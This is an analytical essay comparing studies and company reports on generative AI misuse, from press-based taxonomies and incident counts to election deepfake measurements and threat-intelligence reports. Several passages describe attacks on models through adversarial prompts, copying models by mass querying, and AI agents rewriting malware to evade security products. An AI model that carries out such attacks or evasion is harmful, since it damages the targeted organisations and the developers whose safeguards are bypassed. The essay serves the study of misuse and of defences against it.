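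Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data*, contrasted the nine in ten cases that involved exploitation with harms that AI systems generate themselves. The study can't support that comparison because its definition excludes malfunctions. Iyer and The Decoder also repeated the paper's error of presenting label percentages as shares of cases.

### Google's own products

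404 Media complained about the omission of Google's generative AI tools in general, not only its search answers. The site was also unimpressed by the researchers' call for policymakers, researchers, industry and civil society to work together, which it took as a request that everyone somehow do better. Google did not comment in time for publication.

The definition of misuse explains why the search answers are missing, but not why the paper has nothing on deliberate misuse of Google's models. The authors' search terms included Gemini and Bard, so they did look for such cases. They also say that they recorded which tools people had exploited, where the reporting allowed it, and that the appendices tabulate what they extracted. But the appendices list goals and strategies without a breakdown by tool or company, so readers can't tell how many of the 191 cases involved Google's models, if any.

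Such a breakdown would have had many gaps, because reports of misuse often don't identify the system. *Whose Risks Count?* covers 9,001 incidents involving AI of all kinds up to September 2026. It attributes 3,828 of them to malicious actors and misuse, and for 1,706 of those it found no named company that had provided or deployed the AI. But even a partial table would have answered much of 404 Media's objection.

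The taxonomy also doesn't record where the output spread. That information would have been awkward for Google, which runs a search engine, an advertising business and YouTube, because the dataset includes content farms seeking advertising revenue and higher search rankings. In their summary, Marchal and Xu mention YouTube and Google's election advertising only as places where the company had introduced disclosure rules.

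### The Carnegie Mellon count

The closest comparison is a May 2025 study by Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They selected their 499 incidents by hand from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

Two of the authors practised coding together on a random tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest separately and settled disagreements by discussion. Like the DeepMind team, they report no agreement statistic. When they could not tell from a report whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong. They released their codebooks and coded dataset, which the DeepMind team did not do.

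Li and colleagues could assign several failure modes to an incident, but counted each mode only once per incident. Malicious use, the most common, played a part in 198 incidents, or 40% of the incidents in their study. The DeepMind study could not have produced this figure because it included only cases of misuse. Li and colleagues also counted AI failures that involved no misuse, such as 56 incidents in which a model presented false statements as fact.

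The results agree in several respects. Li and colleagues found that most malicious incidents causing political, psychological or financial harm involved deepfakes. These harms correspond well to the DeepMind goals of opinion manipulation, harassment and fraud. Malicious use was the leading failure mode for images, audio and video, while false statements were prominent in text. Attacks on models were again a small minority, as 19 incidents (4%) involved weakness against adversarial prompts. DeepMind's share is higher, at 12%, at least partly because it includes research demonstrations.

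Li and colleagues also come closer to counting the kind of misuse described in the DeepMind paper's third finding. They coded 80 incidents, or 16%, as "undisclosed or unwelcome use", meaning that somebody used generative AI where others expected human expertise, work or creativity. The category includes students who cheated and publishers who replaced artists, so it is not the same as undisclosed campaigning or content farming. Still, the count suggests that this milder misuse was a substantial minority of what the press reported, well short of the "vast majority". The real number may be much higher, since people who use AI against the rules at school or work have reason to hide it.

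The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate samples would be, because both rely on press reports and include some of the same events. These include the Pentagon picture, the false Putin address and the deepfake of the school principal, for which both give the same headline. The Carnegie Mellon team, using different categories, also found deepfakes of people at the centre of reported malicious use, but this doesn't show that deepfakes were equally central to misuse that nobody reported. The Carnegie Mellon study also can't be used to check the DeepMind ranking of tactics or goals, because its category of malicious use covers many of them. Since its data are public, somebody could apply the DeepMind tactics to them and count cases as well as labels.

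Li and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which most harms were not malicious. They take the difference as a sign that generative AI causes harm in a different way from older systems. This is plausible, since older systems could not easily produce a fake video of a chief executive. But the earlier researchers used language models to classify their incidents, which may explain some of the difference.

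### Counts from 2026

*Whose Risks Count?* classifies 3,828 incidents, 43% of its total, as malicious actors and misuse, which is close to the Carnegie Mellon figure of 40%. The similarity is probably a coincidence. The newer count starts in 2016 and includes systems such as driver assistance, which have little to do with generative AI. About two-thirds of its incidents come from the OECD monitor that Li and colleagues excluded, and a language model assigned each incident only one risk type. Its misuse category combines disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and manipulation, so it can't show whether impersonation has remained the most common tactic since early 2024.

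*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports a much lower figure for malicious use, at 228 incidents, or 17%. That is fewer than the 398 in which a system or its use violated the norms of its setting, such as an app that discussed adult topics with 13-year-olds. The study uses much of Li and colleagues' approach but allows only one failure mode per incident, so an incident that combined malice with weak safeguards counted as malicious use only if the coders judged malice to be the most direct cause. The coders' agreement on failure modes was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect), and they found the line between improper and malicious use among the hardest to draw.

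## Forecast threats compared with observed misuse

Marchal and colleagues contrast their results with "widespread concerns" about highly sophisticated, state-sponsored uses of generative AI, but they don't compare their 191 cases with earlier forecasts scenario by scenario. The contrast looks weaker in such a comparison, because the forecasters expected cheap impersonation and fraud as well as sophisticated attacks.

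### What the forecasters expected

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. They considered technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so their forecast ended in early 2023, just as the DeepMind study's period began. Much of their reasoning concerned the labour that attacks require. A fraudster can send a crude message to thousands of people or research a few victims and write to each one convincingly. Software that did the research would let the fraudster send convincing messages to thousands. They therefore expected more attackers, more victims and better-tailored attacks. They illustrated the risks with invented scenarios, including a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a finance minister, and warned that these were not "definitive forecasts".

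In February 2019, researchers at University College London (UCL) asked 31 people from universities, business, police and government to rank crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Small groups rated each crime on four qualities, and the organisers combined the scores:

severity = min(achievability + difficulty of stopping it, harm + criminal profit)

The formula takes the smaller sum, so a crime ranked high only if it was both feasible and damaging. Fake audio and video ranked first, according to UCL's *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). One example, repeated in Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime*, was a criminal who poses as a couple's son or daughter in a video call to get money from them.

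Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, considered only text-based covert propaganda. They expected cheaper writing to attract more propagandists and help firms that sell propaganda. They also expected campaigns to become harder to discover. Investigators often catch a campaign because many accounts paste the same words, but a language model can word every post differently. If that prediction is right, news reports will tend to miss the campaigns that use AI most effectively.

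In *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in 2023, the UK Government judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. It thought it "unlikely" that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, meaning a 25–35% chance on its scale.

| Forecast | Cheap deception and abuse | More sophisticated attacks |
|---|---|---|
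| Brundage and colleagues | Cloned voices, posing as someone in a video chat, fake videos of leaders | Automated hacking, drone swarms, copying a model by querying it |
| UCL workshop | Fake audio and video | Driverless vehicles used as weapons |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Mass-produced propaganda | Chatbots that persuade people one at a time, models adapted for propaganda |
| UK Government | Fraud, scams, impersonation, CSAM | Faster cyberattacks, data poisoning, help with weapons |

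Marchal and colleagues cite the British forecast as an example of the concern about sophisticated state use. The forecast does warn of cyberattacks and personalised disinformation, but it also places fraud, impersonation and child abuse images among the risks most likely to occur and to do the most damage by 2025. It predicts that criminals will adopt generative AI about as fast as everyone else. The cases from 2023 and early 2024 fit that forecast well. The forecasts lacked any measure of how common each kind of misuse would be, which the DeepMind study supplied, at least for misuse reported in the press.

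The paper's contrast also mixes two meanings of sophistication. Its evidence is that few people attacked AI systems, but a government hacker who uses a chatbot to write malicious software isn't attacking the chatbot. The taxonomy would classify that case as exploitation, alongside voice-cloning scams. States can also use simple tools, and the paper's examples include a Chinese disinformation campaign about wildfires in Hawaii. The large share of exploitation therefore doesn't show that state-sponsored misuse was rare or crude.

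### Synthetic images in the 2025 Canadian election

News reports can't show how much of what voters see is synthetic. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the federal election on the 28th, and ran the images through an automated detector. AI models then classified each flagged post's apparent message and its author's political leaning. The researchers use "deepfake" much more broadly than most people do, for any AI-generated image, even a cartoon or an edited logo.

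The detector flagged 5.9% of the images: 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. Just under half of the flagged images were non-political or harmless, such as memes. On X, flagged images received 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. The accounts that posted the most synthetic images mostly had small followings.

When the team tested the detector on images that people had checked by hand, it caught 77.9% of the synthetic ones and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real ones. A simple correction allows for both kinds of error:

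true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (5.9 − 0.8) / (77.9 − 0.8), or about 6.6%, so the detector's mistakes hardly affect the main result.

A bigger limitation is the study's coverage, which leaves out cloned voices, video and private messages. To reduce spam, the researchers also excluded X accounts with fewer than 100 followers, which may have removed newly created fake accounts. View counts also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

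Opinion manipulation was the most common goal in the press reports DeepMind analyzed, yet harmful political images drew almost no attention in Canada. These findings are compatible, because a fake picture of a party leader can make the news even if few voters see it. Livernoche and colleagues did find that realistic fabricated images, though less common, drew more views than most other political categories. They conclude that a few credible fakes are more dangerous than many obvious ones.

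### Where the victims were

In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) argues that computer scientists spent nearly a decade preparing for the wrong deepfakes. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection published from 2017 to 2025 and found that 389 addressed a specific threat. Of those, 276 (71%) dealt with manipulated video of public figures and 111 with audio. Only one dealt mainly with non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) made by victims' peers, and none with live scam calls. Ten of 13 widely cited test datasets also focused on public figures.

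Raza's explanation is that researchers can easily share videos of celebrities' faces, but can't circulate non-consensual intimate imagery and aren't allowed to collect child sexual abuse material at all. Raza adds that reviewers find a paper easier to judge if it uses a familiar dataset.

Raza found no documented case in which a fake video decided a national election in 2024, but harm appeared elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. A wave of deepfakes in South Korea in August 2024 affected more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. Complaints to the FBI that mentioned synthetic media rose more than tenfold over the years for which Raza had figures.

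The direction of this argument is convincing, but the comparison is rough. Raza presents the foundation's videos as evidence of NCII made by peers, although they are CSAM and the figures don't show who made them. The search also found few papers from security and human-computer interaction conferences, where, as Raza acknowledges, researchers more often treat deepfakes as a problem of misuse or policy. And voice cloning hardly looks neglected, since more than a quarter of the papers cover it. Raza criticizes those researchers for testing their methods on recordings when victims need a warning during a phone call.

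Papers and victims have no common unit, so the figures can't show what share of research each threat deserves. They do show how much a ranking depends on what is counted. Sexual deepfakes would probably have placed much higher if the DeepMind study had ranked misuse by number of victims.

### What companies see in their own logs

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers late 2025, describes frequent attempts to copy Google's Gemini models. The copier sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts. Brundage and colleagues had listed a version of this attack in 2018, but the DeepMind dataset contains only one case labelled model extraction, and it is a research demonstration. The attack also fits DeepMind's definition of model extraction only loosely, because the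 definition requires someone to obtain a model's internal design or parameters, and this method copies abilities without them.

The copying came from private companies and researchers. Google saw no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia instead used Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and help with code. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that none had achieved "breakthrough capabilities". It also found none of the propaganda that users had requested from Gemini in circulation. The publication includes some of the information about Google's own models that the DeepMind paper left out.

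Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described more serious misuse, in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic connects to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents rewrote its malware whenever security products detected it. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the group had stolen. AI did much of the work between those steps, but the operation fell short of the full automation that British officials had thought unlikely by 2025.

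Anthropic also found a lone activist and several criminals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. These cases change how to read the DeepMind finding about "minimal technical expertise", because low skill no longer implied a simple attack. In 2023, a person without technical skills could clone a voice or generate a fake photograph, but by 2026 such a person could attempt a serious break-in.

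These cases don't show how common such operations are. Anthropic says that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Companies also have interests in what they publish. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories, including its competitors DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying its models.

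Company logs also miss some misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign against critics of the government. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI could not have observed those models, and it learned of the wider campaign largely through the user's editing requests.

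Findings in the same publication partly test the forecasts about propaganda. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make messages more persuasive and campaigns larger. OpenAI found that some posts from a single AI-written batch received tens of thousands of views while others received almost none, and it thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered most. Chatbots that try to persuade people individually did appear, but in fraud rather than propaganda. Scammers in Cambodia used a flirtatious AI "receptionist" to draw Indonesian men towards human staff, who pressed them for money. OpenAI estimates that the operation defrauded hundreds of people a month but could not verify the scammers' own figures.

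OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that groups misusing AI were adding it to their existing routines instead of building new ones around it. This agrees with Marchal and colleagues' observation that impersonation scams, forgery and invented personas are much older than generative AI.

### Rare threats that could do great damage

A count of cases is a poor guide to priorities if some threats are rare but very harmful. What matters is expected harm:

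expected harm per year = expected cases per year × average harm per case

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 scams a year cost victims $5,000 each, for a total of $50 million, and that an attack on a power grid would cost $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The attack's expected cost is $100 million a year, twice that of the scams. Yet there is about a 90% chance that ten years of news reports would contain no such attack.

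The UCL ranking doesn't solve this problem. Participants ranked crimes in order, so a crime that would be a thousand times more harmful than the next one could still be only one step above it. The formula also gives a catastrophe a low score if its feasibility is low, however bad it would be.

Nobody knows whether the chance of a grid attack is really 1%. If it is one in a thousand, the attack has an expected cost of only $10 million and the scams deserve more attention. Preparation also uses up resources, such as the decade of detection research Raza cites. Raza claims that the evidence now justifies shifting effort away from political deepfakes, but doesn't rule out that a damaging one will appear.

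A predicted disaster may not happen partly because people prepared for it. Raza notes that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the political fakes of 2024. Years of warnings may have made them more alert, even if automated detectors contributed little.

The case for preparation is strongest where a single successful attack would be disastrous. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026) describes an international scientific review that lists biological weapons alongside deepfakes and cyberattacks as growing concerns. According to the British forecast, people seeking such weapons still had to obtain materials, equipment and know-how, but these barriers had been falling. A developer deciding whether to keep its safeguards against biological misuse can learn little from the absence of news stories, because the safeguards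 are meant to prevent any cases.

Marchal and colleagues don't argue against such safeguards. They want safety tests to reflect observed misuse, and they call for continued monitoring.

### What follows for defences

Goldstein and colleagues list four things a propaganda campaign needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that believes it. Defenders can intervene at any of these points, but the researchers found no single intervention that would solve the problem. Many scams have the same four requirements.

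To counter deception that relies on trust, Marchal and colleagues recommend prebunking, which means showing people how a manipulative technique works before they encounter it. They cite a 2022 study, co-written by Beth Goldberg, who is also one of their group, which found that prebunking helped people resist misinformation on social media. The DeepMind paper proposes extending the method to AI-enabled deception but doesn't test it. Prebunking seems well suited to calls from a supposed relative in trouble, since someone who knows about voice cloning may hang up and call the relative back. It does little for a girl whose classmates are sharing fake nude pictures of her, because the pictures can humiliate her even if everyone knows they are fake.

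Marchal and colleagues are more doubtful about detection tools and watermarking, which adds a hidden mark to AI-generated content. They call these methods promising but "far from panaceas", because people who misuse AI will adapt to them. British officials also judged watermarks unreliable in 2023.

The detector used on the Canadian data wrongly flagged only 0.8% of real images in testing, but synthetic images were so rare on Bluesky that, at that rate, more than a third of its flags there would have been false alarms. The share would be far higher for a telephone company that screened millions of ordinary calls for a few cloned voices. Raza still wants more research on detection during calls and on people's own devices, but acknowledges that phone lines distort the traces that current detectors look for.

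Marchal and colleagues say that developers may need to restrict what a model can do, or how people may use it, where the risk is high and other measures fall short. Restricting realism would also affect legitimate uses, because a more realistic voice improves audiobooks as well as scams. A developer could instead restrict the imitation of real people, for instance by requiring proof of consent before cloning a voice, but that would not stop anyone running an unrestricted model at home.

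One company's refusal may also change little. ChatGPT refused when the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.
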